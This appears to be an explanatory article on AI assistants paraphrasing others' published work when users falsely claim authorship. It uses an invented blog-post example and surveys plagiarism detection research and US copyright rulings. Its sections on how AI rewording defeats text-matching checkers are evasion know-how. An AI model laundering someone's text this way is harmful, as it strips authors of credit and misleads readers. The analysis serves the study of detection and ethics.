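# Rewording Someone Else's Published Text as One's Own: How AI Assistants Handle False Authorship Claims

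## What the user asks for and what the assistant cannot see

People routinely paste a passage into AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude and ask for it in different words. This is ordinary editing when the passage is the user's own. In a false authorship claim, the user says "I wrote this" about an article, paper or blog post that someone else published, and the assistant turns that person's work into text that looks original.

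Consider an invented case. A user pastes a blog post of about 900 words into an assistant and types above it: "I wrote this, make it read differently from the original." The post is called "Why We Stopped Charging Late Fees". Its real author is Joan Pellerin, who runs a tool library, a place that lends out drills and ladders the way a public library lends books. She published it on her own blog two years ago. The user copied the title and the body but not the byline or the web address. The post begins:

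> Nobody keeps a belt sander for four months because the job takes four months. They keep it because they owe us eleven dollars and would sooner not discuss it.

Pellerin then argues that late fees scare off the borrowers who are already late. She says the library dropped its fees one March and had volunteers phone people instead, and that 44 of the 63 overdue tools came back within six weeks. She admits to one failure, a tile saw that was never returned, and ends by advising other tool libraries to phone borrowers before charging them.

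The assistant's version might open like this:

> People usually keep a sander all season because they owe a small fine and would rather avoid discussing it at the desk, not because they are still sanding.

The reworded version keeps hardly any of Pellerin's phrases, but it still has the sander, the fine and the embarrassment in the same order, and the 44 tools and the missing saw further down.

### The people involved and what each of them knows

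The user knows who wrote the post, where it came from and what the new version is for. Pellerin, who wrote it, does not know the conversation is taking place. She can find out only if the new version appears somewhere public and she comes across it and recognises it.

The eventual reader might be an editor, a teacher or a visitor to the user's website. That person sees the user's name on the text and has no particular reason to suspect that it rewords someone else's.

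The rights holder, the person or body that owns the copyright, is often not the person who wrote the text, so a true authorship claim leaves the question of permission open. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Definitions*, an author owns the copyright at first and can assign it in writing to someone else, such as a publisher. The employer counts as the author of a work made for hire, which includes anything an employee prepares as part of the job. Pellerin owns the copyright in her post, but if she had written it as a salaried employee of a city library service, the city would probably own it. She could then truthfully say "I wrote this" and still have no right to license a new version.

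The assistant sees the message and the pasted text, which would be identical if Pellerin had pasted her own post with the same ten words above it. Some assistants can search the web, and a model may have seen the post during training, but the request alone doesn't show whether the user wrote it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude "typically cannot verify" what users claim about themselves or their intentions. It adds that a user who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for any harm that follows.

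That seems a fair way to divide the blame between the user and the assistant. Pellerin still loses the credit for her work, however the blame is divided. Anthropic also wants Claude to weigh harm to third parties such as Pellerin, but the assistant cannot tell from the message that she exists.

### Three parts of one request

The user's message claims authorship ("I wrote this") and asks for the text to be reworded ("make it read differently from the original"). It doesn't state the intended use, which people seldom explain to a writing tool. The authorship claim can also be merely implied, as in "tidy up my post", or missing, as when a user pastes a text without comment and leaves the assistant to assume they wrote it.

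Each part of the request affects how ethical the whole request is. The table starts with the dishonest version and then changes one part at a time.

| Authorship claim | Instruction | Intended use | What the assistant helps the user do |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Make it read differently | Publish under the user's name | Pass off Pellerin's post as the user's own |
| True | Make it read differently | Publish under the user's name | Prepare a second version of the user's own post |
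| False | Correct the spelling | Publish under the user's name | Tidy a copy that Pellerin could still recognise |
| False | Make it read differently | Keep as private study notes | Restate a post for one person, with no reader to mislead |

The user who asks for spelling corrections is just as dishonest and means to do the same thing with the result, but the assistant's work adds very little to the deception. Pellerin's sentences are still on the page, and anyone who searches for one of them has a good chance of finding her blog. When the user asks for rewording instead, the assistant's work removes that chance.

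The same task can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how the user intends to use the result. In Anthropic's example, Claude should tell a user how to whittle a knife, but should refuse a user who asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill their sister. Rewording requests are harder to judge because users rarely reveal a bad purpose. Instead, they claim to have written the text, which makes almost any purpose sound harmless. If the claim is true, publishing a new version under the user's name deceives nobody about who wrote it.

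If Pellerin had told the user to do whatever they liked with her post, presenting it as their own would be acceptable in some settings. Audiences know that politicians have speechwriters, for example, and few feel cheated. But the definition in *Plagiarism*, the University of Oxford's guidance for students, covers presenting another source's work as one's own "with or without consent of the original author". A student who handed in Pellerin's post with her permission would still be deceiving the examiner, because an author's consent does not remove the reader's interest in knowing who wrote a text.

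Anthropic treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that someone else freely commits with the assistant's help, and compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Rewording falls somewhere between the two, because the user makes the false claim of authorship but the assistant writes every sentence that hides the copying. A closer comparison might be a locksmith who opens a front door for a stranger who says "I live here". The locksmith does the whole job, and whether it is a service or a burglary depends on whether the stranger lives there, for which the locksmith has only the stranger's word.

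### Four terms

Plagiarism is presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own without acknowledging the source. Copyright infringement is unauthorised use of protected expression, such as copying, distributing or adapting a post without the rights holder's permission. Penn Libraries' *Is plagiarism a form of copyright violation?* treats them as separate matters that may overlap. According to Brigham Young University's *Plagiarism and Copyright Infringement*, writers generally avoid plagiarism by giving credit and avoid infringement by getting permission, unless an exemption covers the use.

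Plagiarism and copyright infringement can each occur without the other. Anyone may reprint or rework a magazine essay from 1880 whose copyright has expired, but publishing it as one's own is still plagiarism. If the user reprinted Pellerin's whole post in a paid newsletter with credit but without her permission, she could still complain of infringement. In the running example, publishing the new version under the user's name would be plagiarism. Whether it would also be infringement depends on how much of Pellerin's expression survives the rewording, which is a question for legal tests. An assistant that checked only for copyright infringement would therefore miss some cases of plagiarism.

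A close paraphrase rewords a source but keeps its content, order and argument and adds nothing of substance. The University of London warns students that altering a few words or closely following the structure of someone's argument is plagiarism if they do not give due acknowledgement. The Office of Research Integrity, a US government body concerned with research misconduct, gives examples of bad paraphrases of a textbook paragraph about potassium and sodium ions. One swaps "driven" for "triggered" and "excess" for "surplus". Another replaces the names of the elements with K and Na and reverses the first two sentences. The office classes both as plagiarism even though both cite the textbook in a footnote.

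An assistant's rewrite of Pellerin's post for the user would change nearly all the wording, which is much of what the office asks of a good paraphrase. But the office's own example of a good paraphrase begins by attributing its information to a textbook, and the rewrite would not mention Pellerin.

Text laundering means changing a text to hide its origin so that it can be presented as original. Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) uses the language of laundering for running copied or machine-written text through a rephrasing tool to pass it off as one's own. The same 900 reworded words would be a close paraphrase whatever the user intended, but they would be laundering only if the user meant to hide where they came from.

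### Misreading, value error and a gap between them

Suppose the assistant rewords the post, and the user publishes it and receives compliments for it. Something has gone wrong, but we cannot tell what from the outcome alone.

The assistant may have misread the situation, meaning that it got a fact about the request wrong, in this case who wrote the post. An assistant can care about authors' interests and still help the user wrong Pellerin, because it takes the user to be the author. ("Care" means that its responses change when an author stands to lose, and "takes" means that it responds as it would if the user's claim were true.) A value error is an error about what matters morally. In that case the assistant has every indication that the post is Pellerin's and that the user means to publish it as their own, but it rewords the post anyway because her loss has little or no effect on what it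 does.

Most people would forgive a human editor who made the factual mistake in good faith, but would be slower to forgive one who knew the truth and did not care. An editor who overlooked Pellerin's name at the top of the page would also have made an honest mistake, but would deserve less sympathy for it.

Another possibility is that the assistant recognizes the post as someone else's, and would not put the user's name on Pellerin's exact sentences, but fails to see rewording as a way of taking her work. If it thinks only the wording belongs to her, it will mistake the instruction to reword for a way to avoid plagiarism. Many people make the same mistake, perhaps because teachers so often tell them to "put it in your own words". Oxford evidently expects it from students, since its guidance warns that avoiding plagiarism is not a matter of changing enough words to get a paraphrase past the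 examiner.

People can fail in this way too. Lawrence Blum wrote in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994) that one of the most important moral differences between people is whether they see the moral features of a situation. Being good at deliberating is of little use to someone who doesn't notice that there is something to deliberate about.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) draws a similar distinction by dividing moral reasoning into identifying the relevant facts, converting them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations against each other, and recommending an action that fits. In Pellerin's case, the relevant fact is that she wrote the post. The assistant should conclude from this that a reworded version under someone else's name takes credit that is hers, then weigh her credit against the user's wish for help. A misreading is a failure to identify the fact,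 and a value error is a failure in the weighing. An assistant that does not see rewording as taking fails at the second step. It knows that Pellerin wrote the post and would weigh her credit properly if it considered it, but it does not recognize that the rewording takes that credit from her.

That middle step is hard to build into a system. *Position* (2026) points out that a system must settle which aspects of a situation are relevant before it can apply any moral norm, and that current approaches offer no general method for doing so. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to pick out what matters from noisy, unfiltered information "moral sensitivity", and objects that most test scenarios already highlight the morally relevant features. Those features are not highlighted in the tool library request, which looks like an editing job because most of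 the text the assistant sees is about belt sanders.

Kilov and colleagues also list noticing missing information as a separate ability. Here the assistant has no confirmation of who wrote the post and hasn't been told what the new version is for. An assistant that notices both gaps might still reasonably go ahead, but it would be making a choice rather than simply carrying out an instruction.

The explanations call for different remedies, and small changes to the request would help to tell them apart. Suppose the user had left Pellerin's byline in the paste and said that the post was hers and that the new version would be published under the user's name. An assistant that had only misread the original request would refuse. If it still complied, the next test would be to ask it to put the user's name on the post without changing a word. An assistant that refused this but agreed to reword the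 post would be treating the wording as the only thing Pellerin owned. An assistant that agreed to both would have a problem with its values that better evidence about authorship would not fix.

An assistant can also mistake an author for a plagiarist. Suppose a trade magazine asks Pellerin for a fresh version of her post, and she pastes it in with the same ten words. An assistant that cares a great deal about authors could wrongly guess that someone else wrote the post and accuse her of stealing it.

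## How rewording defeats the tools that trace a text to its source

Editors, teachers and publishers who suspect copying usually start with text matching, in which software compares a document with a stored collection and looks for shared strings of words. Turnitin and iThenticate are commercial examples. They are good at finding verbatim copying, even of a few sentences, but a thorough rewording leaves very few shared strings to find. Methods that don't rely on exact wording can find some of the sources that text matching misses, but they usually cost more to run, and some regularly flag writers who have copied nothing.

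### Text matching step by step

In 2003 Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, described the method behind MOSS, a widely used checker for programming homework. Applied to ordinary prose, it works like this:

1. Normalise the text. The software removes punctuation, extra spaces and capital letters, so that changing them does not hide a copy.
2. Cut the text into overlapping sequences of a fixed length. In five-word sequences, the opening of Pellerin's post gives "nobody keeps a belt sander", then "keeps a belt sander for", then "a belt sander for four", and so on.
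3. Hash each sequence, which means turning it into a number by a fixed formula. The same words always give the same number, and a computer can compare numbers much faster than phrases.
4. Look the numbers up in an index, which lists the documents in the collection that contain each one.
5. Report the overlap, usually as a percentage with links to the matching documents.

An index of every number would be much larger than the documents themselves, so the software keeps only a selection. Schleimer and colleagues slide a window along the list of numbers and keep the smallest one in each window. If two documents share a long enough passage, the software keeps at least one of the same numbers for both, because the same words produce the same numbers in the same order. With sequences of k words and windows of w numbers, the method catches every shared passage of at least w + k − 1 words. With five-word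 sequences and windows of four numbers, that means any shared run of at least eight words, even if the copyist shuffled the paragraphs.

According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), MOSS drops the numbers for the most common sequences and looks up the rarest first, since a rare sequence appears in fewer candidate documents.

Searching a large collection for reused text doesn't require expensive hardware. In *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*, Citron and Ginsparg (2014) used seven-word sequences to compare about 757,000 articles in arXiv, a public repository of research papers. Their index took up 12 gigabytes of memory and handled hundreds of lookups a second on inexpensive hardware.

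They also acknowledged that the method measured only overlapping text, not the reuse of ideas, and that it compared the articles only with each other, so it would have missed a passage copied from a website. Likewise, any checker whose collection does not include Pellerin's blog cannot match even a verbatim copy of her post.

### A sentence with every fifth word changed

The sequences need to be long enough that the software doesn't report phrases everybody uses, but short enough that small changes don't break every match.

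Suppose that Pellerin's post includes this 20-word sentence:

> When we stopped charging late fees last March we asked several volunteers to phone everyone who still had our tools.

A text of n words contains n − k + 1 sequences of k words, so this sentence contains 16 five-word sequences. Now suppose that someone publishes a version in which every fifth word is different:

> When we stopped charging overdue fees last March we got several volunteers to phone anybody who still had our equipment.

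Sixteen of the 20 words are the same and in the same places, and anyone who saw the two sentences side by side would call one a copy of the other. But none of the 16 five-word sequences match, because each includes one of the changed words. The software doesn't count partial matches, because changing one word in a sequence produces a different number, just as changing all five would.

Checking shorter sequences recovers some of the evidence. Eight of the sentence's 18 three-word sequences remain after the changes, but they include "who still had" and "volunteers to phone", which appear in many texts unrelated to Pellerin. Real systems therefore add shorter sequences and other checks to the basic method, and a failure on one sentence does not mean that a commercial service would miss a whole document. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that accepts words of similar meaning in place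 of exact ones, which might well connect "late fees" with "overdue fees".

AI assistants usually change far more than every fifth word. The longest run of words that the assistant's opening sentence shares with Pellerin's opening is "because they owe".

### What plagiarism checkers found in reworded papers

Murdock and Tadinada (2025), in *Can AI Tools Reliably and Effectively Detect Plagiarism in Scientific Writing?*, tested a plagiarism checker on copied text before and after AI tools reworded it. They built three short papers on dental imaging and jaw tumours by pasting together 18 paragraphs from published articles. In repeated runs, SmallSEO, a free plagiarism checker, flagged the copied paragraphs 90 times out of 90 and identified a correct source 75 times. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bard, the forerunner of Google's Gemini, then produced 15 rewritten papers with 90 paragraphs in total, of which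 SmallSEO flagged three.

The researchers collected their data between August and November 2023, so both chatbots are now very old. They also tested only one free checker on a small set of paragraphs. The drop from 90 to three is too large to put down to chance, but a professional service might have performed differently.

A later experiment used newer models and iThenticate, a plagiarism checker that many journals rely on. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite published health papers into three new manuscripts. The team also altered the figures to suit a slightly different group of patients and corrected mistakes by hand. Each manuscript took about two hours.

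| Subject of the manuscript | Model | Overall similarity | Highest match with one source | Overall similarity with the reference list included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart health and gum disease | GPT-5 | 26% | 5% | 37% |
| Body shape and infertility | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| Oxidative balance and kidney disease | GPT-4o | 14% | 2% | 25% |

The overall score adds up small matches with many documents, and health papers share a lot of standard phrases, so even a score of 26% may not indicate plagiarism. The publisher Springer Nature advises editors to pay more attention to the match with each individual source, and says that 1% to 5% is generally no sign of plagiarism. None of the three manuscripts had a match above 5% with any single source.

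So a person with widely available chatbots can turn published papers into a manuscript that passes this particular check with an afternoon's work. Three manuscripts are too few to show how often this would succeed, and Maupin and colleagues do not suggest that theirs would have got past a responsible journal's editors and reviewers.

The team also searched for published studies based on a large public survey of Americans' health and found 411 that analysed the same combination of exposure and outcome as another paper, covering 156 combinations in all. For example, six papers published within a year examined oxidative balance and kidney disease. The number of redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of papers using the survey roughly doubled.

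The study does not show that people produced the 411 papers in the same way as the three test manuscripts. The researchers identified the duplicates from titles and abstracts and did not check whether any full text was a rewording of another. Two teams can analyse the same public data without knowing about each other, and the first paper on each combination did not repeat anyone's work.

Maupin and colleagues say they cannot tell from the duplicates how the papers came about. They also write that they see no plausible explanation for the surge except concealed authorship, in which customers pay a business that mass-produces manuscripts to list them as authors. The timing fits that explanation, but it would also fit a rise in honest but hasty researchers using AI to analyse a dataset they barely know, a possibility the article also raises.

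### Looking past the exact words

If a text has been reworded, a checker has to compare something other than the wording. The main methods differ in what they require and how they fail.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | A collection that includes the source text | Low: an index of word sequences | Misses reworded passages |
| Vocabulary search | A collection that includes the source text | Low: an index of single words | Works best on long texts with unusual terms |
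| Comparison of meaning | The same collection, and a language model to process it | Higher: the model must process every passage | Flags independent texts about the same subject |
| Comparison of structure or references | Both texts, or a short list of likely sources | High: a detailed comparison of each pair | Texts of the same kind often share a layout and a reading list |
| Search of stored AI outputs | An AI company's records | Storage, upkeep and loss of privacy | Only the company can run it |

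Vocabulary search ignores word order. A common version called BM25 scores each document in the collection by the words it shares with the suspicious text and gives rare words more weight, so "sander" would count for much more than "because".

Comparison of meaning relies on embeddings. A language model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then measures how close two lists, a and b, are to pointing in the same direction:

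similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the directions are identical. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold, and the software flags any pair that scores above it. With a lower threshold, the software catches heavier rewording, but it also flags more texts that merely discuss the same topic.

PAN, a long-running series of text analysis competitions, compared such methods when it revived its plagiarism task in 2025 after a ten-year break. The organisers took pairs of scientific papers on similar subjects (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*). In most pairs, they replaced between 20% and 100% of the paragraphs in one paper with paragraphs from the other, reworded by versions of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral. The competing programs received both papers and had to find the reworded paragraphs and match them to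 their sources.

An older program that looks for shared word sequences found 8% of the plagiarised text in the competition's 2025 data. It had found 35% in the 2012 data, where 99% of what it flagged was plagiarised. The best embedding model found 82% of the reworded text in the 2025 data, but only 58% of what it flagged was plagiarised, so a teacher who took every flag as proof would make many false accusations.

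The organisers also included papers with no plagiarism in which an AI model had reworded some of the paper's own paragraphs. An honest author who used an assistant to polish a draft would produce similar text. Two of the embedding models flagged these innocent paragraphs at a higher rate than the plagiarised ones, one of them at about twice the rate. The four competing teams' programs flagged innocent paragraphs less often than plagiarised ones. Greiner-Petter and colleagues suspect that the weaker models struggled because the two papers in each pair already covered similar topics.

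If another tool library dropped its late fees and blogged about it, the post would probably mention embarrassed borrowers, overdue drills and phone calls. A program that compared meanings might rate it as very close to Pellerin's post even if its author had never heard of her.

### Finding the source in a large collection

The programs in the 2025 competition already had the source text. A teacher or editor usually has only the suspicious text, and finding the source is the harder part.

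Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had GPT-4o reword 480 research papers into what looked like proposals for new research. When GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a proposal together with its source, each detected the plagiarism about 89% of the time. When they had to find the source through an academic search engine, the rate fell to 68.5% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for Claude. The researchers also ran 36 of the proposals through Turnitin, which caught none. Every proposal was plagiarised, so these tests did not measure how often each method would wrongly flag original work.

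*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition in which the only task was to find the sources of a text. Four freely available models blended two, three or four real papers into each of 200 fake ones, and the competing programs had to pick out the originals from a collection of 100,000 articles.

Plain vocabulary search did surprisingly well, placing on average 58% of a fake paper's sources among its top ten results, compared with 45% for an embedding model alone. The organisers attributed this to the technical terms in physics and computer science, which often remain even after heavy paraphrasing. The winning team combined the two approaches and searched for one sentence at a time, placing 85% of the sources in the top ten and 96% in the top hundred.

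This is much better than exact text matching managed in 2025, and it suggests that a rewritten scientific paper is often traceable if someone makes the effort. There are several reasons not to expect the same success everywhere:

- The organisers selected fake papers that still contained recoverable traces of their sources. They also made 543 papers without this selection, and vocabulary search was then less likely to rank a true source near the top. Some of those papers may have kept too little of their sources to count as plagiarism at all.
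- Every fake paper had sources in the collection. A search engine always puts something at the top of its list, and the competition did not test what happens when the suspicious paper is innocent.
- A 900-word blog post about borrowing tools gives a search engine fewer rare terms to work with than a physics paper does.

However, the fake papers blended several sources, and an assistant that rewords a single post has less reason to drop any of its content. Programs also traced the papers written by the two larger, more capable models more successfully than those written by the two smaller ones, which seem to have lost more of the original material.

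### What tends to survive a rewrite

A rewording that keeps the meaning of Pellerin's post must also keep most of its details, such as the recovery of 44 out of 63 tools.

The organisers of the 2026 competition noticed that language models rarely change numbers when rewording a text, so they tried a program that compared only the numbers in each text. It placed 17% of the sources in its top ten out of 100,000 articles, which is far too low for a reliable detector but remarkable for a program that ignores the words. In the 543 unselected papers, the figure fell to about 9%. A plagiarist can also change the numbers on purpose, as the Surrey manuscripts showed, although inventing new figures for a study is fabrication as well as plagiarism.

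References can also survive rewording. Two of the three Surrey manuscripts kept the original references, and including the reference list raised their similarity scores by 11 percentage points each. The third had updated references, and its score rose by only two points. Text-matching systems often leave out reference lists because honest papers on the same subject cite many of the same works.

Some detectors use that discarded information by checking whether two texts cite the same sources in the same order. This can work even when someone has completely reworded the text or translated it into another language. But the text must have references, and Pellerin's blog post has none.

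The order of the argument is harder to disguise without writing something new. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 research documents written by AI systems. The experts judged 24% of them to be plagiarised, and the source papers' authors confirmed those judgements. In one proposal, every step of the method corresponded to a step in an existing paper, but the terms were different, with "resonance graph" replacing "weighted adjacency matrix".

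Reviewers in an earlier study had read that proposal without noticing the resemblance. They were judging how novel and practical the idea was, whereas the 13 experts knew they were looking for a source. Telling people to look for plagiarism could also make them too ready to find it. In four cases, researchers who wrote the supposed source papers lowered the experts' similarity score by two points or more on a five-point scale.

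Software may eventually do more of this work. Greiner-Petter and colleagues argued after the 2025 competition that detectors would have to compare structure, ideas and chains of reasoning, since matching passages would become less common. But papers can share a structure without any copying. The 411 health papers drew on one survey and mostly used the same few statistical methods, so many of them would follow the same outline anyway.

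Shared mistakes are useful evidence of copying because independent writers are unlikely to make the same ones. Suppose Pellerin had wrongly described 44 out of 63 tools, about 70%, as "three quarters". A second post with the same numbers and the same mistake would be hard to explain as a coincidence. But an assistant rewording the post might correct the arithmetic without being asked, which would remove the evidence.

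These features are better evidence of a text's source together than separately. Another library might easily have 63 overdue tools, but it is much less likely to have also recovered 44 of them in six weeks and lost a tile saw.

Even with strong similarity, a checker can't tell from the match alone who copied whom, or whether anyone did anything wrong. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes an AI system for judging whether research is new. The software flags similar passages of 30 words or more, but a person makes the final judgment. The overlap might have an innocent cause, such as a longer version of the same paper or a shared author. Pellerin's reworked post for a trade magazine would match her original in every respect described here.

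### Searching an AI company's own records

The company that runs an assistant could keep copies of everything the assistant writes and let people check suspicious texts against them. Krishna and colleagues (2023) tested this on three language models in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They stored each model's answers, reworded them with a separate program and then searched the store for the originals. Searching by shared vocabulary identified 96% to 98% of the most heavily reworded answers, while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written texts.

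The method remained fairly accurate as the number of stored texts grew. With 15 million, it still identified 97% of reworded passages in a set based on books and 80% in a set based on Wikipedia. But it identified fewer than a quarter of passages about 20 words long. The researchers estimated in 2023 that storing ChatGPT's output would take about five terabytes a month, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk.

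These experiments tested only whether a particular model had written a text. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of detection methods, describes a store of this kind that keeps the user's message as well as the model's reply. In Pellerin's case, the user's message would contain the whole post, with "I wrote this" typed above it, so the record would connect the post to the reworded version however little wording they shared.

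Almost nobody could look at the records, which only the company has and which contain the private conversations of millions of people. Krishna and colleagues warn that even a service that answered only yes or no could leak information about what the model had written for other users. Data-protection law may also limit what a company can store. The survey suggests that courts could order access during a legal dispute, but Pellerin would need to suspect something before she could start one. If the user had run a downloadable model on their own computer, no company would have a record.

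Nor would a match settle who wrote the post, since Pellerin could have sent the same message herself.

### Detecting AI writing is a different task

Plagiarism detectors look for a text's source, while AI-writing detectors estimate whether a machine produced the text, usually from patterns in the wording, and don't identify a source. The two can give opposite results for the same document. In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, researchers had ChatGPT write 30 short medical papers. The papers scored an average of 5% for plagiarism, and all scored 100% for AI writing.

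AI-writing detectors identify machine-reworded text with much less certainty. Murdock and Tadinada ran their rewritten papers through two detectors. The first put the average likelihood of AI writing at 26% to 51%, depending on the subject. The second gave 38% for one subject and zero for the other two.

People were no better at telling original text from machine paraphrase, even with models that are now outdated. In *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022) recruited 105 participants, about half of whom read single paragraphs and decided whether each was original or machine-paraphrased. They were right 82% of the time when a commercial tool had only swapped in synonyms. The largest model in the study was GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. When it had done the paraphrasing, participants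 were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

The other participants rated the quality of the writing, giving GPT-3's paraphrases 3.92 out of 5 for clarity and the originals 3.98. PlagScan, a commercial plagiarism checker, did no better than chance at picking out GPT-3's paraphrases. The test was a little unfair, since the originals also came from existing texts, and a tool built to find matches should flag those first.

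GPT-3 itself was the best detector in the study, scoring 64% to 67% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Software does better on easier material. Wahle reports in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2025) that trained models reached 89.6% accuracy on plagiarism cases from Wikipedia, compared with 78.4% for people.

None of these scores measures the ability to find the source. The participants could not have traced a paragraph to its author, and Wahle and colleagues note that their detection models give no references to support their results. They recommend using such models only to select passages for closer examination and having a team of experts make the decision, because a false accusation could end a researcher's career.

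Evidence of AI writing has also become less informative as more honest writers use AI. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) points out that several major scientific conferences now accept partly AI-written papers, and calls AI-writing detection less relevant to finding plagiarism than it used to be. If Pellerin and the user each asked the same assistant to reword her post, an AI-writing detector would be as likely to flag her version as the user's.

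## What copyright and plagiarism rules say about a close paraphrase

Suppose Pellerin finds the reworded post, and it clearly came from hers. In the United States she can sue over the copying, but her case gets weaker the more thoroughly the assistant has reworded her post. She has very little chance of suing over the lost credit. Universities, research funders and publishers act on lost credit however much the wording has changed, but only against people who study, work or publish with them.

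### Free ideas and protected expression

US copyright protects an author's expression, not the ideas or facts expressed. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, quoted in full in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026), denies protection to any idea, procedure, method, principle or discovery, however the author describes it. Anyone may therefore publish the advice that tool libraries should phone late borrowers before charging them.

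Expression is more than exact wording, though. The Act also gives the rights holder the exclusive right to prepare derivative works, or works based on an existing one. The Act's examples include translations, abridgments and condensations. Pellerin could object to a Portuguese translation of her post even though it would keep almost none of her words.

To win an infringement case, a rights holder must prove that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to its protected parts, according to an opinion on AI summaries by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025). Plaintiffs rarely have direct evidence of copying, so they usually prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two texts share features unlikely to be a coincidence. To judge substantial similarity, the court asks whether an ordinary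 person would overlook the differences and conclude that one author had copied the other. If the work mixes protected and unprotected material, as most nonfiction does, the court compares only the protected part.

In the running example, the user plainly had access to the post, having pasted in all of it. The 44 tools recovered out of 63 would help Pellerin prove copying, but those figures are facts, so they would not count towards the substantial similarity needed to show infringement.

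Suppose the user had published only this:

> One tool library stopped charging late fees and had volunteers phone its borrowers. Within six weeks it had recovered 44 of 63 overdue tools.

These two sentences contain the most useful thing in Pellerin's post, and they almost certainly don't infringe. The full rewrite is riskier because it also keeps her anecdotes, her opening joke and the order of her points. Courts can protect an author's original selection and arrangement of material even when they can't protect the material itself, so a version that follows Pellerin's choices for 900 words might infringe without repeating any of her sentences. Each of those choices is minor on its own, though, and many blog posts move from an anecdote to a result to a moral.

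A federal appeals court decided a similar case in 1999. Comline, a business information company, sold abstracts of articles from Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper publisher, and translated some of them into English. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Nihon Keizai Shimbun, Inc. v. Comline Bus. Data, Inc.*, many of the abstracts were word-for-word translations with the same structure as the originals, and the court rejected Comline's defence of fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses. But a literal translation follows its source more closely than most rewordings do. The court also held that a writer who reports the facts in a different arrangement, with different sentence structure and phrasing, takes nothing that copyright protects.

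### Novels, news reports and scientific papers

How closely someone can paraphrase a text without infringing copyright depends on the kind of text. Haviv and colleagues describe a range from "thick" to "thin" protection, based on how much original expression remains after a court sets aside the work's facts, ideas and conventions.

Copyright protects a novel broadly because the novelist invented most of what is in it. Someone who retells a novel in completely new sentences may still infringe by reproducing its characters, their relationships and the plot.

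News reports get thin copyright protection because they consist mostly of facts. Haviv and colleagues write that copyright protects a mostly factual news article only against verbatim copying. That seems too strong, since Comline lost a copyright case over translated news articles.

Scientific papers may be the easiest texts to reword lawfully, because Section 102(b) excludes their methods and findings from copyright as procedures and discoveries. Yet methods and findings are what researchers most want credit for. The AI-written "resonance graph" proposal, for example, copied another paper's method, which copyright does not protect.

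Pellerin's post reports real events, but a court would probably find more of her own expression in it than in a news report, because of the jokes and the way she tells the story. Analysis can also count as an author's expression. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, a New York court found in 1976 that a newspaper's abstracts of a brokerage's research reports were not fair use, even though the court accepted that nobody can copyright news.

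### What US courts have decided about AI summaries and paraphrases

The recent rulings concern companies that built AI systems, not users who published reworded text, and most came early in their cases. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a claim, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support the claim.

| Case | Texts in dispute | Decision | Stage |
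|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Investigative Reporting v. OpenAI | Mostly bullet-point summaries of news articles | Not substantially similar (April 2025) | The court dismissed the claim over summaries, and the plaintiff cannot refile it |
| Authors Guild v. OpenAI | A plot summary and a sequel outline based on George R. R. Martin's novels | A jury could find them substantially similar (October 2025) | Claim goes ahead; fair use undecided |
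| Advance Local Media v. Cohere | 75 outputs based on news and magazine articles | Publishers' claims are plausible (November 2025) | The parties were still exchanging evidence in June 2026 |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS | Legal summaries reworked as questions | Summaries protected, use not fair (September 2026) | Back in the trial court for the remaining issues and damages |

Judge Sidney Stein, who decided both OpenAI cases, found that the news summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, and arranged the facts differently. Six months later he refused to dismiss the novelists' claim. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's case note *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) quotes his view that a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* conveyed the novel's "overall tone and feel" by repeating its plot, characters and themes. The two results fit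 the distinction between thin and thick protection.

The copyright scholar Matthew Sag thinks the second ruling went too far. He argues that if a short summary is substantially similar to a whole novel, so are the many plot summaries on Wikipedia (reported in Diab, 2026, *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*). Stein decided only that a reasonable jury could find substantial similarity, so Sag's objection may still succeed.

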